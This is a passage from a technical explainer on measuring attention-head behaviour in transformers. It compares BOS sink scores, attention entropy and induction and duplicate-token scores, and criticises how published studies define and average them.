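The formula gives the high-numbered heads the shallowest slopes, although Schallon describes them as the steepest. With 16 heads, a key 500 tokens back gets a penalty of about 354 in head 0 and only 2 in head 15, so head 0 can hardly attend to a distant BOS token. A simpler explanation for the pattern may therefore be that sinks form in the heads that can reach position 0.

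For the repair test, Schallon gave the collapsed heads of the 1.7-billion-parameter model new random query, key and value weights. He set their output weights to zero and trained only the reset heads. Two rounds increased the number of healthy heads from 242 to 379 out of 384. Training the collapsed heads without resetting them recovered none.

The effect on predictions was mixed. Perplexity fell from 17.0 to 15.1 on the training text but rose from 21.5 to 28.8 on 12 other prompts. In a second version, trained on web text, perplexity on held-out web text fell from 32.4 to 29.3. There was no comparison model with the same extra training but no reset heads, so it isn't clear how much of that gain came from the repair. Resetting 14 healthy heads along with the collapsed ones reduced perplexity on the training text further, to 12.7, so the benefit doesn't depend on a head having collapsed.

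The health count is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a newly randomised head has no sink and may need a lot of training to form one. The web-text version had been trained on about 1.6 million tokens after three passes, whereas sinks in the models of Gu and colleagues took at least hundreds of millions to form. The test shows that these heads can have low BOS scores, at least for a while, but not that the original model was worse for having sinks.

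### Whether a high score means a useless head

Some ablation results suggest that heads with high BOS scores contribute little. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Removing a head with a high BOS score consistently had little effect. MMLU is only one kind of test, though, and a head that contributes little there could contribute more on other text.

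In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that head 26 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B is a sink on Wikipedia text but not on GitHub code. They call such heads active-dormant. Averaging the BOS score over mixed text can easily hide the active behaviour. If a head gives BOS 0.95 of its attention on prose and 0.10 on code, and one sequence in twenty is code, its average BOS score is 0.91, which looks like that of an idle head. Scoring each kind of text separately would reveal the difference.

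A head can also switch between attending to BOS and attending to another token within a sentence, as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does. Barbero and colleagues found that its value vector for BOS was the smallest in their example and the one for the apostrophe was the largest. The head therefore adds little to the residual stream most of the time, when it attends to BOS, and a lot when it attends to the apostrophe. Induction heads similarly attend to BOS and add little when the current token has not occurred before.

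A head's effect depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura et al., 2025) therefore uses several measures to find inactive heads, including the average weight on the first token, the size of that token's value vector and the size of the head's output. A head that gives BOS all its attention produces no output if the BOS value vector is zero, but if that vector is large, the head adds the same vector at every position, which may still affect later layers.

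There is also evidence that some sink heads affect the model's predictions. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the researchers intervened on individual heads of Pythia models and ranked them by how much each intervention changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads behaved as sinks, especially early in training. The researchers excluded these sink heads from further analysis, so the role of these heads remains unclear.

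In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) identify a role for some heads that attend heavily to BOS. They gave Gemma-2 9B sums with answers that were one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and asked for 3+3. The model can infer the rule and answer 7. Using path patching, they found ten heads with a direct effect on this answer. Some of these, all in the last two layers, attend mainly to the current token and BOS. They note that researchers commonly interpret the attention to BOS as a no-op. The attention to the current token still matters, because other heads have written information about the added 1 at that position, and the late heads read it. Such a head could give 0.7 of its attention to BOS and still use the other 0.3 to help produce the answer.

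## Entropy and sharpness

The previous-token and BOS scores each measure attention to one chosen position. Attention entropy has no target position. It measures how evenly a head spreads its attention over all the keys it can see. For query position i, the formula is

H[i] = −Σ A[i,j] log A[i,j], with the sum over j from 0 to i,

where a weight of zero adds nothing. The entropy is 0 when one key gets all the attention. It reaches its maximum, log(i+1), when all i+1 visible keys get equal shares. Because this maximum grows with position, researchers often divide by it:

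normalised entropy = H[i] / log(i+1).

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is undefined at position 0, where only one key is visible and log 1 = 0, so the average over positions has to start at position 1.

With natural logarithms, exp(H[i]) is the effective number of attended tokens. A head that splits its attention evenly among k tokens has an effective number of exactly k. For an uneven row, it is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give the same entropy. (The participation ratio, which uses squared weights, is another count of this kind.)

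Sharpness can mean either one minus the normalised entropy or the largest weight in the row, and these measures can give different results. Suppose two heads each give 0.5 of their attention to one token. One head gives the remaining 0.5 to a single other token, while the other spreads it evenly over 200 tokens. The largest weight is 0.5 in both rows, but the effective numbers are 2 and about 28. The largest weight still sets a lower limit on the effective number, which is at least 1/m if no weight exceeds m. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's broadest heads typically give no word more than 10% of their attention, which implies an effective number of at least 10.

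Attention entropy is older than most of the scores in this field. Vig and Belinkov (2019) applied it to GPT-2 small in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* and credited it to Ghader and Monz (2017). Zhai and colleagues later used it to monitor training, and in 2023 linked very low values, which they called entropy collapse, to unstable training.

### Differences between published measures

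Entropies from different papers are often not comparable. Clark and colleagues report theirs in nats (natural logarithms), while *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) uses bits (base 2). One nat is about 1.44 bits. Normalising an entropy by its maximum removes this difference if both use the same base. Readers also have to check the direction of the scale, because the 2024 paper converts its entropy into a concentration score on which high values mean narrow attention.

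An entropy score also depends on which queries it includes. *Integral Transformer* (2025) uses only the last token's row, because that token can attend to the most others. But a single query position can be unrepresentative. Clark and colleagues calculated entropy separately for the classification token, which BERT uses to summarise its whole input. In most layers its average entropy was close to the average over all queries, but in the last layer it was 3.89 nats, equivalent to uniform attention over about 49 tokens in segments of at most 128.

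In a model with a causal mask, dividing each row's entropy by the logarithm of the full sequence length gives lower values than dividing by log(i+1). A head that always spread its attention evenly would average about 0.80 over 128 positions instead of 1. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides by the logarithm of the number of visible positions and also tests two variants. One keeps only the k largest weights, the other keeps only the first 256 visible positions, and both rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1.

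Normalised entropy can also hide differences in how many tokens a head attends to. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables, with heads that attend over blocks of columns. One first-layer head had a normalised entropy of 0.22 on two datasets, one with 4 blocks and the other with 35. This is equivalent to attending evenly to about 1.4 blocks in the first dataset and 2.2 in the second.

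### Averaging patterns or averaging entropies

A researcher with attention patterns from many inputs can compute the entropy of each row and then average the results, or average the patterns first and then compute the entropy, and the two methods can give opposite answers about whether a head's attention is sharp.

Averaging attention patterns across inputs before computing entropy can make a perfectly sharp head look as if it spreads its attention evenly. For example, a head with 100 visible keys might give all its attention to a single key, but a different one on each of 100 inputs. Every row has an entropy of 0, so the average entropy is 0 and the effective number is 1. In the averaged pattern, each key has a weight of 0.01, so the entropy is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, and the effective number is 100.

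Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average of attention rows is never lower than the average of their entropies. The two are equal only when the rows are identical. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues warn against averaging attention patterns before computing entropy. Averaging first has little effect on the entropy score of a previous-token head, which attends to the same place on every input. But an induction head's target moves with the repeated text, so averaging first could make the head look diffuse.

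The gap between the two results reflects how much a pattern depends on the input. Vig and Belinkov measured this dependence with a variability score. They compared each attention weight with its average over inputs at the same pair of positions, added up the absolute differences, and divided by twice the total attention. The score is 0 for a pattern that never changes and 0.99 for the hypothetical head above. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token head, 4.11, had the lowest score, 0.004. A head that always spread its attention evenly would also score 0 despite having maximum entropy, so variability and entropy measure different properties.

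Averaging over heads causes a similar problem. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the weights of all heads in a layer before taking the entropy. Two heads that each attend fully to a different token then give an entropy of log 2, although each head's own entropy is zero. The result is therefore a score for the layer, not for either head.

*Value Residual Learning* (2024) reduces each sequence's attention matrix to a vector of token importance and computes the entropy of that vector. If importance means the total attention that a token receives, a previous-token head gives nearly every token the same importance, so its entropy is close to the maximum, while a head that always attends to BOS has an entropy of 0. The measure captures whether different queries attend to the same tokens, not whether each query is selective. The paper describes higher values as stronger clustering, although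 its formula gives higher values when importance is more even.

### The effect of the BOS token

In the invented example from the first section, heads P, I and S each distribute their attention over six keys. Head P's row has an entropy of 0.65 nats, and dividing by log 6, or 1.79, gives 0.36. Leaving out BOS means dropping its weight, rescaling the other weights to sum to 1, and dividing the new entropy by log 5.

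| Head | Largest weight | Normalised entropy | Effective number | Normalised entropy without BOS | Effective number without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.9 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| I | 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| S | 0.94 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 0.97 | 4.8 |

With BOS included, the sink head S looks like the sharpest of the three. Without BOS, it looks by far the most diffuse. The reason becomes clear when the entropy is split into two parts. If b is the weight on BOS and H_rest is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling, then

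H = −b log b − (1−b) log(1−b) + (1−b) H_rest.

For head S, H_rest is 1.56 nats, but the formula multiplies it by only 0.06, so it contributes 0.09 nats to the total entropy of 0.32 nats. A large weight on BOS therefore makes it hard to tell from the total entropy how the head distributes the rest of its attention.

Leaving out BOS creates the opposite problem, because the value of 0.97 describes only 6% of head S's attention. To address this, Vig and Belinkov also excluded any query that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token. The exclusion mattered in GPT-2 small, where the first token of a sentence received 57% of attention on average and more than 97% in some heads. Their rule removes head S's row but keeps those of P and I. The entropy of a strong sink head is then computed from the few queries where it attends elsewhere, so it should appear alongside the head's BOS score.

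Excluding the first token can also reverse the ranking of real models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, averaged entropy over all layers and heads of three Llama models. With the first token included, the average was 1.21 nats for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.40 for the 1-billion-parameter model, so the larger model looked sharper. Without the first token, the averages were 2.61 and 2.42, so the larger model looked more diffuse. In effective numbers, the larger model's average rises from about 3 tokens to about 14.

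Entropy measures how concentrated a head's attention is, regardless of which keys receive it. Swapping head P's weights on BOS and the previous token would turn it into a sink head without changing its entropy. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) pairs entropy with a measure of how far each head attends, because a head can attend locally and still spread its attention over many neighbours.

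Low entropy is also weak evidence that a head is specialised. Ballout et al. (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, suggest that it can be a sign of specialisation, but head S has the lowest entropy in the example and may be doing nothing. Gupta and colleagues found two heads in the first layer of TabPFN with almost the same normalised entropy, 0.22 for one and 0.22 to 0.24 for the other. Removing one had the largest effect of any removal on the simpler dataset, while removing the other had almost none.

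Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter, but their results cast doubt on whether it is necessary. On the larger dataset, a third head had a normalised entropy of at least 0.63 in every layer where they report it, yet removing it in one late layer had about half the effect of the most damaging removal.

### Entropy and head types in protein models

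Entropy can still help to separate head types when combined with scores that show where a head attends. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, used it this way in ESM-3 and ESM-C, two models that predict hidden amino acids in proteins. Like BERT, these models have no causal mask. The team studied proteins in which a segment occurs twice, with some amino acids changed between the copies.

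For a protein of L amino acids, the input has L+2 tokens, because the model adds one at each end. The entropy score for one protein is

entropy score = (1/L) Σ H[i] / log(L+2), with the sum over i from 1 to L.

The two boundary tokens count as keys but not as queries. Pomerants and colleagues averaged this score over about 3,000 proteins. They computed the entropy of each row before averaging, which avoids the error that comes from averaging patterns.

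They first identified the heads that mattered most for predicting amino acids in the repeated segments, which left 149 of the 1,152 heads in ESM-3. They then computed several features for each head, rescaled the features to the same mean and variance, and grouped the heads with k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of clusters by similarity. With three clusters, each cluster's average feature values in ESM-3 were as follows.

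| | Relative-position heads | Induction heads | Amino-acid-biased heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 99 | 7 | 43 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.324 | 0.537 | 0.765 |
| Relative-position score | 0.992 | 0.667 | 0.817 |
| Induction score | 0.026 | 0.650 | 0.045 |
| Amino-acid bias | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.128 |
| Context sensitivity | 0.080 | 0.761 | 0.283 |
| Repeat focus | −0.002 | 1.003 | 0.108 |

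The relative-position score is high when the most attended key is always at the same distance from the query. It is one minus the standard deviation of that distance, measured as a fraction of L. A head that always attended to BOS would score about 0.71, so the induction heads' 0.667 is low. Amino-acid bias measures how far a head's attention to the 20 amino acids differs from their distribution in the data. Context sensitivity measures how much the pattern changes on an altered version of the protein.

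In a sequence of 200 tokens, the three average entropies would correspond to about 6, 17 and 58 effective tokens. ESM-C had the same order, with averages of 0.306, 0.503 and 0.706. Induction heads had the second-lowest entropy in both models, although they might be expected to have the lowest, since each has a precise target.

The repeat focus score suggests why. It compares the largest weight in each row between queries inside and outside the repeated segments:

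repeat focus = log (average largest weight inside repeats / average largest weight outside repeats).

The induction heads' score of 1.003 means that their largest weight is typically about 2.7 times as high inside the repeats as outside them. The relative-position heads are equally sharp inside and outside the repeats. An induction head's middling entropy is therefore probably an average of sharp rows where it finds a match and broad rows where it doesn't. Computing entropy separately for the two sets of queries would test this directly.

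The clusters don't establish that entropy alone can identify a type. Pomerants and colleagues found that the average of every reported feature differed between clusters (p < 0.01), but k-means had used the same features to form the clusters, so differences were almost guaranteed. The choice of three clusters also depended partly on judgement. In ESM-C, one standard criterion slightly favoured two clusters, but they chose three, partly because using two tended to merge the amino-acid-biased heads with the relative-position heads.

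### Dependence on sequence length

Dividing by the maximum entropy gives a head that spreads its attention evenly a score of 1 at any length, but it doesn't make other heads comparable across lengths. The next table gives the normalised entropy of three invented heads as the number of visible keys grows.

| Head | 10 keys | 100 keys | 1,000 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to every key | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
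| Half its attention on each of two keys | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| One key's dot product 5.7 above all the others | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

The last head applies the same rule at every length, but its favoured key receives 0.97 of the attention with 10 keys and only 0.23 with 1,000, because each additional key takes a small share.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this happens to any softmax head whose dot products stay within fixed limits. If the largest and smallest dot products in a row of n keys differ by δ, every weight lies between

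e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n.

With δ fixed, all the weights approach zero as n grows. They show that the limits exist in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and softmax attention. Every head in such a model must therefore become diffuse on sufficiently long inputs. Barbero and colleagues prove that a previous-token head can be as sharp as desired, but their proof assumes a fixed maximum length, so the two results are compatible.

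The context length at which the effect matters depends on δ. In Gemma 2B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. With 4,000 keys, a head with the average δ could give at most 0.07 of its attention to any one token, while the head with the highest δ could give more than 0.99. The theorem guarantees that even the head with the highest δ will eventually become diffuse as context length grows, but perhaps only at lengths not used in practice.

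Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy, averaged over ten training runs, was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The head's attention became more even as the sets grew. To counter this, they sharpened the softmax by an amount that depended on each row's entropy. Accuracy with 1,024 items rose to 57.7%, a reliable but small improvement.

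Later work has looked at replacing the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses α-entmax, a function that can give keys a weight of exactly zero. The paper considers a row in which k keys share a high dot product and all the others share a lower one. If the gap between them is at least

k^(−(α−1)) / (α−1),

each of the k keys gets a weight of 1/k and the rest get nothing, however many there are. The entropy then stays at log k. With α = 1.5 and a single favoured key, a gap of 2 is enough. With softmax, the same gap would give that key only 0.007 of the attention among 1,000 keys.

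A head with a diffuse attention pattern can still pass on its information. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) analyses very small transformers in which attention divides each token's effect on the prediction by the sequence length. Normalising the output, which rescales the vector to a standard size, can compensate for this shrinkage. Rescaling doesn't change the vector's direction, so it can't remove what irrelevant tokens have added. It also doesn't change the attention pattern, so the entropy stays high even when the later layers receive a strong signal.

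## Induction scores on repeated sequences

An induction head's target depends on the text, unlike the targets of the previous-token and BOS scores. When the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict it again. The name refers to inductive reasoning: if B followed A once, B will probably follow A again. The induction score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

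Olsson and colleagues call this attention prefix matching. They also require an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to, so a high induction score isn't enough to identify one. They had used the name more loosely in their earlier work on two-layer models, for a group of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together.

### How the induction circuit works

Suppose a text contains A B and later A again. To predict B, the model has to find the position whose previous token was A. A head in the first layer can't do this because its key at B's position contains information about B and perhaps about the position, but not about A. This is why induction heads appear in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

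The two-head mechanism described in the first section solves this problem. Let t[i] be the token at position i, e(t) the vector for token t and M = W_O W_V the OV matrix of the previous-token head. After that head has acted, and leaving aside position vectors and the output of other heads, the position of B holds

e(B) + M e(A).

The second term is a record of the token before B.

The later head acts at the second A. It builds its query from e(A) and compares it with a key at each visible position j. The dot product includes the term

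e(t[i])ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K M e(t[j−1]),

where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head and M to the earlier one. Training can make this term large when t[i] and t[j−1] are the same token and small otherwise. The second A then matches the position of B, where the later head's OV circuit reads e(B). The head therefore uses one part of the vector to find the position and another part to decide what to copy.

These steps work for any tokens A and B. Olsson and colleagues point out that the head can complete sequences that never occurred in training, because it doesn't use a memorised table of common word sequences.

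If this account is right, the weights of the two heads should fit together. Hoogland and colleagues measured the fit in their two-layer model with a K-composition score,

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖),

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K comes from the later head, W_OV = W_O W_V comes from the earlier head, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes in directions that strongly affect the later head's keys. The heads that would become previous-token and induction heads began to compose between training steps 900 and 6,500. The later pair's prefix-matching scores rose only between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The connection in the weights therefore came before the attention pattern that depends on it.

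In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in five Pythia models, which have MLPs and range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Heads with the induction pattern had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did (p ≤ 0.0083 throughout). This supports the two-head account for these heads as a group, but an individual head could still work differently, as GPT-2's second induction mechanism shows.

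### Scoring a repeated block

The usual test takes a block of N random tokens and repeats it once. Without a BOS token, the first copy occupies positions 0 to N−1 and the second occupies positions N to 2N−1. The token at position i in the second copy also occurs at position i−N, so the token that followed it is at i−N+1. The formula is

induction score = (1/N) Σ A[i,i−N+1], with the sum over i from N to 2N−1.

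A head that spread its attention evenly would score the average of 1/(i+1) over positions i in the second copy, which is about 0.69/N. For N = 50 this is 0.014. Putting a BOS token in front barely changes this baseline, though it can change the heads' scores.

The formula selects only pairs in which the key is exactly N−1 positions before the query. A head that always attended 49 positions back would therefore score perfectly with N = 50 without matching any tokens. Varying N exposes such heads, as the next table shows for three invented heads.

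| Head | N = 30 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to every key | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Always attends 49 tokens back | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A match raises the dot product by 6 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The last row shows a true induction head, in which the key after the matching token has a dot product 6 higher than all the others. Its score still drops as the block gets longer, because attention is divided among more keys. A score of 0.36 with N = 500 can therefore come from the same mechanism as a score of 0.84 with N = 50, so researchers comparing heads across models should use the same values of N.

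Averaging over several values of N doesn't always rule out a fixed look-back. The second head in the table still averages 0.33. Reporting the score for each N separately is safer. One can also run the head on a sequence with no repeats and read off the same entries. An induction head's score should drop to about the baseline, while a positional head's score stays the same.

Hoogland and colleagues avoided the problem with a different layout. Each of their 10,000 sequences has 128 tokens, starting with BOS, and only one token repeats. It occurs once in each half, at random positions, so the distance between the two occurrences varies across sequences. If the second occurrence is equally likely to be anywhere in the second half, the even share is about 0.011.

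A single repeated token is also a harder test than a repeated block. From the second token of a repeated block, at least two tokens in a row match the earlier copy. A head that needs two matching tokens before it attends could do well on the block and fail when only one token repeats. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows for such heads, because the match can involve the current token, recent tokens or both.

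Accidental repeats can also lower the score. If a token occurs twice within the block, an induction head has two valid targets and may divide its attention between them. With 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000, the chance of a repeat is about 2%. With the vocabulary of 5,000 that Hoogland and colleagues used, it would be about 22%. They kept the repeated token and its successor out of the rest of the sequence, and Bayat Makou and colleagues drew their tokens without replacement.

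### Why researchers use random tokens

In ordinary text, a head can attend to the right token for reasons unrelated to repetition. Hoogland and colleagues illustrate in-context learning with the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Their model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and during the stages when the induction circuit formed, it got better at predicting these pieces after the name's first appearance. An induction head could do this by attending from a later "D" to the earlier "urs", but a head that attends mainly to names or unusual word fragments might also attend to the same token.

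Using random tokens rules out most of these alternatives. No token in the block is a more natural continuation than any other, so a head with a general preference for some kind of token will attend to the target only by chance. The model also can't have learned the sequence during training.

The choice of random tokens can still affect the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested literal sequence copying, in which a model is given five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and has to predict the target. Each sequence draws all its words from one of four frequency bands, which the researchers matched for word length. Pythia 70M got 30.1% right with the rarest words and 67.0% with the most common. The four larger models got at least 92.9% right in every band.

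Most entries in a large vocabulary are rare, so a test that samples uniformly from the vocabulary uses mostly rare tokens. In a very small model, that could make induction look weaker than it is on common tokens. The accuracy figures don't show whether this happens, because a model can fail by attending to the wrong token or by attending to the right one and not copying it. Scoring attention separately for rare and common tokens would distinguish these two failures.

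### Duplicate-token heads

Some heads attend from a repeated token to its own earlier occurrence rather than to the token after it. The duplicate-token score uses the same runs as the induction score and shifts the target by one position:

duplicate-token score = (1/N) Σ A[i,i−N], with the sum over i from N to 2N−1.

The even-spread baseline is the same as before. A pure induction head scores 0 on this measure and a pure duplicate-token head scores 1. The offset is now N, so a head that always attends N positions back would also score 1, and N has to vary here too.

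A duplicate-token head doesn't need a previous-token head, because it can compare token vectors directly. But the current position holds the same token as the earlier occurrence, so a first-layer head that used only token vectors would give both positions the same dot product. The earlier one could then get at most half of the head's attention. To score above 0.5, the head needs positional information to ignore the current position.

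Wang and colleagues found both duplicate-token heads and induction heads in GPT-2 small when they studied sentences with a repeated name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John".

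Wang and colleagues found that later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" is a repeated name and as a pointer to where it first occurred. The duplicate-token heads supply the same information more directly. The later heads then steer the model away from "John", which leaves "Mary". If the model used the induction heads only to repeat what followed the first "John", they would be a hindrance here, since "gave" follows the second. So a head can have exactly the attention pattern that the induction score measures while the model uses it for something other than continuing a sequence.

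Duplicate-token heads and induction heads can also belong to the same circuit. In GPT-2's second induction mechanism, the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token, as a duplicate-token head does. An early-layer head with a high duplicate-token score could therefore be the first half of an induction circuit.

### Different measures under similar names

Researchers disagree on which of these two targets an "induction" or "prefix-matching" score refers to, and they use different inputs. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for browsing attention heads. They describe its induction score as the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues, computed on a standard dataset instead of repeated random strings. The next table compares the definitions.

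| Source | Name | Input | Attention from | Attention to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Prefix matching | Repeated random tokens | A repeated token | The token after an earlier occurrence |
| Wang and colleagues | Induction heads | Sentences with a repeated name | The second mention | The token after the first mention |
| Wang and colleagues | Duplicate-token heads | Sentences with a repeated name | The second mention | The first mention |
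| Hoogland and colleagues | Prefix-matching score | Random tokens, one of them repeated | The second occurrence | The first occurrence |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Induction score | Literal sequence copying | The last token | Its earlier occurrence |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Target attention | Literal sequence copying | The last token | The token after its earlier occurrence |
| Luger and colleagues | Induction score | A standard text dataset | A repeated token | The token after an earlier occurrence |

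The two definitions differ by one position, which can change a head's score greatly. In the invented example from the first section, head I gives 0.70 of its attention to the token after the earlier B and 0.04 to the earlier B itself. Its induction score would be 0.70 under the definition of Olsson and colleagues and 0.04 under that of Bayat Makou and colleagues.

The entry for Hoogland and colleagues follows their written definition, which may be a mistake. They cite Olsson and colleagues as the origin of the score, and report that it rose for two second-layer heads that compose with previous-token heads, while the model became better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Heads in an induction circuit should attend to the token after the first occurrence of the current token, so their attention to the first occurrence should stay near zero. The simplest explanation is that the researchers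 measured attention to the usual target but described it wrongly. If they did measure attention to the first occurrence, the rising scores would be evidence of duplicate-token heads, and only the composition scores and improved predictions would support the presence of induction heads in this model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues state that their induction score measures the duplicate-token pattern, and they measure the standard pattern separately as target attention. They report induction scores of 0.031 to 0.054, although the values in their table run from 0.027 to 0.055. With a BOS token in front, the last position can attend to 22 tokens, so uniform attention would give each token 0.045. A reader who mistook the reported scores for standard induction scores might conclude that the Pythia models hardly use induction on a task that requires it.

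The researchers attribute the low values to the choice of target. That is probably only part of the reason, because the values appear to be averages over all the heads in a model, and most heads aren't induction heads. At a cutoff of 0.15 on target attention, 100 of the 1,088 heads in the five models show the standard induction pattern. If those 100 heads gave the correct target 0.5 of their attention and the rest gave it 0.01, the average would be only about 0.055. An average over all heads is therefore a poor measure of induction, whichever target it uses.

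In Pythia 1.4B, 7 of the 384 heads (1.8%) count as induction heads when the target is the earlier occurrence of the current token, and 25 pass the cutoff when the target is the token after it. These counts aren't fully comparable, because the first also requires the induction score to clearly exceed the head's other scores. When Bayat Makou and colleagues applied the same labelling rule with each target, 86.9% of heads kept the same label.

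Because N is fixed in their layout, the target word is always 15 positions before the last token and at the same place in the sequence, so a purely positional head could pass as an induction head. The K-composition result makes it unlikely that most of the 100 heads are of this kind. To find circuits, the researchers compared each sequence with a corrupted version in which random words replace the second copy of the five-word prefix. This comparison could also serve as a control, because a positional head would attend to the target in both versions, whereas an induction head should do so only when the prefix repeats.

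### Fuzzy induction

All the definitions in the table require the same token to occur twice. Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads in large models also complete patterns in which the earlier tokens are only similar to the current ones: if the text contained A* B* and the current token A resembles A*, the head helps the model predict something that resembles B*. This matters to their broader hypothesis that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning (the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text), because exact repeats alone would be a narrow basis for it. They describe their evidence as preliminary and indirect, and for large models it is mostly correlational.

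Luger and colleagues found heads that fit this description in Claude Haiku 3.5, a model much larger than GPT-2 small. One of them matches by sound: in a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. Other heads match antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", the first items of two lists, or words across languages. Early-layer induction heads often copy literally, while heads in the middle layers tend to match more loosely.

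To see what the poetry head was matching, they split its dot product into parts. They used features, directions in the model's internal vectors that often correspond to a recognisable property of the text. If the vector at the query position is approximately a sum of features f_m with strengths a_m, and the vector at the key position a sum of features g_n with strengths b_n, then the dot product is approximately

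Σ a_m b_n f_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K g_n, with the sum over all pairs of features.

Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes. In a literal induction head, the largest term would pair "the current token is X" with "the token after X". In the poetry head, a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line pairs with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The two kinds of head differ only in how they find the position to attend to. The OV circuit does the same thing in both, and in the poetry head it reads that the attended token is a line break and promotes a line break.

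This similarity explains why the same circuit can support both. An earlier head stores information at a position about the previous word, which can include its sound or meaning as well as its identity. The later head only has to compare the query with the relevant part of that information.

Luger and colleagues say their induction score remains useful but does not track fuzzy induction, because it compares tokens. The poetry head also performs some ordinary induction. In the same example, it attends from the "'m" in "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". A literal score could therefore flag the head as interesting but would capture only part of what the head does.

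The repeated-block test can fail on fuzzy heads in two ways. A head that matches words by meaning should usually match identical tokens too, so it could get a high score and look like a literal induction head. A head that matches rhymes at the ends of lines may get a low score, because a block of random tokens has no lines of verse and the relevant features might never be active. Repeating the block with some words replaced by related ones, such as "uncle" for "aunt", would help identify the first kind of head. Identifying the second kind requires text that contains the structure the head responds to.

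Words that span several tokens raise a related problem. Suppose "Mr." occurs twice, and "D", "urs" and "ley" follow it the first time. The induction score measures attention from the second "Mr." to "D". A head that handles whole words might attend to "ley" instead, because by that position the model has processed the complete name. The head would be repeating the name by the same general rule, but its induction score would be zero. The standard test can't reveal such a head because it uses random tokens, which don't form words.

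### Scores on random and natural text

Luger and colleagues' score avoids some of these problems because it uses the kind of text that the model normally processes. They don't report scores for the same heads on both kinds of input, so their work doesn't show how often the two scores disagree, but there are several reasons to expect that they sometimes do.

In natural text, an induction head often has more than one valid target. If "the" has occurred ten times with a different word after it each time, a perfect induction head might give each of those ten words 0.1 of its attention. Its score is 0.1 if the attention is averaged over the ten pairs, but 1 if the attention to all valid targets is added up. The two methods agree on a repeated block of distinct random tokens, because each repeated token has only one earlier occurrence. On natural text, a researcher has to choose one method and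 report which, and averaging over pairs will understate induction for common tokens.

A natural-text score can also be too high. When "Mr. Dursley" appears a second time, attention from "Mr." to the earlier "D" counts towards the score. One head that Luger and colleagues studied seems to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying which person or thing the text is about to mention. Such a head could attend to the earlier "D" because the name is relevant at that point, whether or not "Mr." came before it. On random tokens, where no token is more relevant than another, the same head should score close to the baseline.

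A head that scores high on natural text and low on random tokens could therefore be a fuzzy induction head, a head that attends to relevant content, or a literal induction head that works poorly on rare tokens. Changing the earlier text can help distinguish them. If a researcher replaces the first "Mr." with an unrelated word and leaves the name in place, a literal induction head should stop attending to "D" from the second "Mr.", while a head that attends to relevant names should be less affected. The effect on a fuzzy head should fall between the two, depending on how closely the new word resembles the old one.

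## What a head copies and how much it writes

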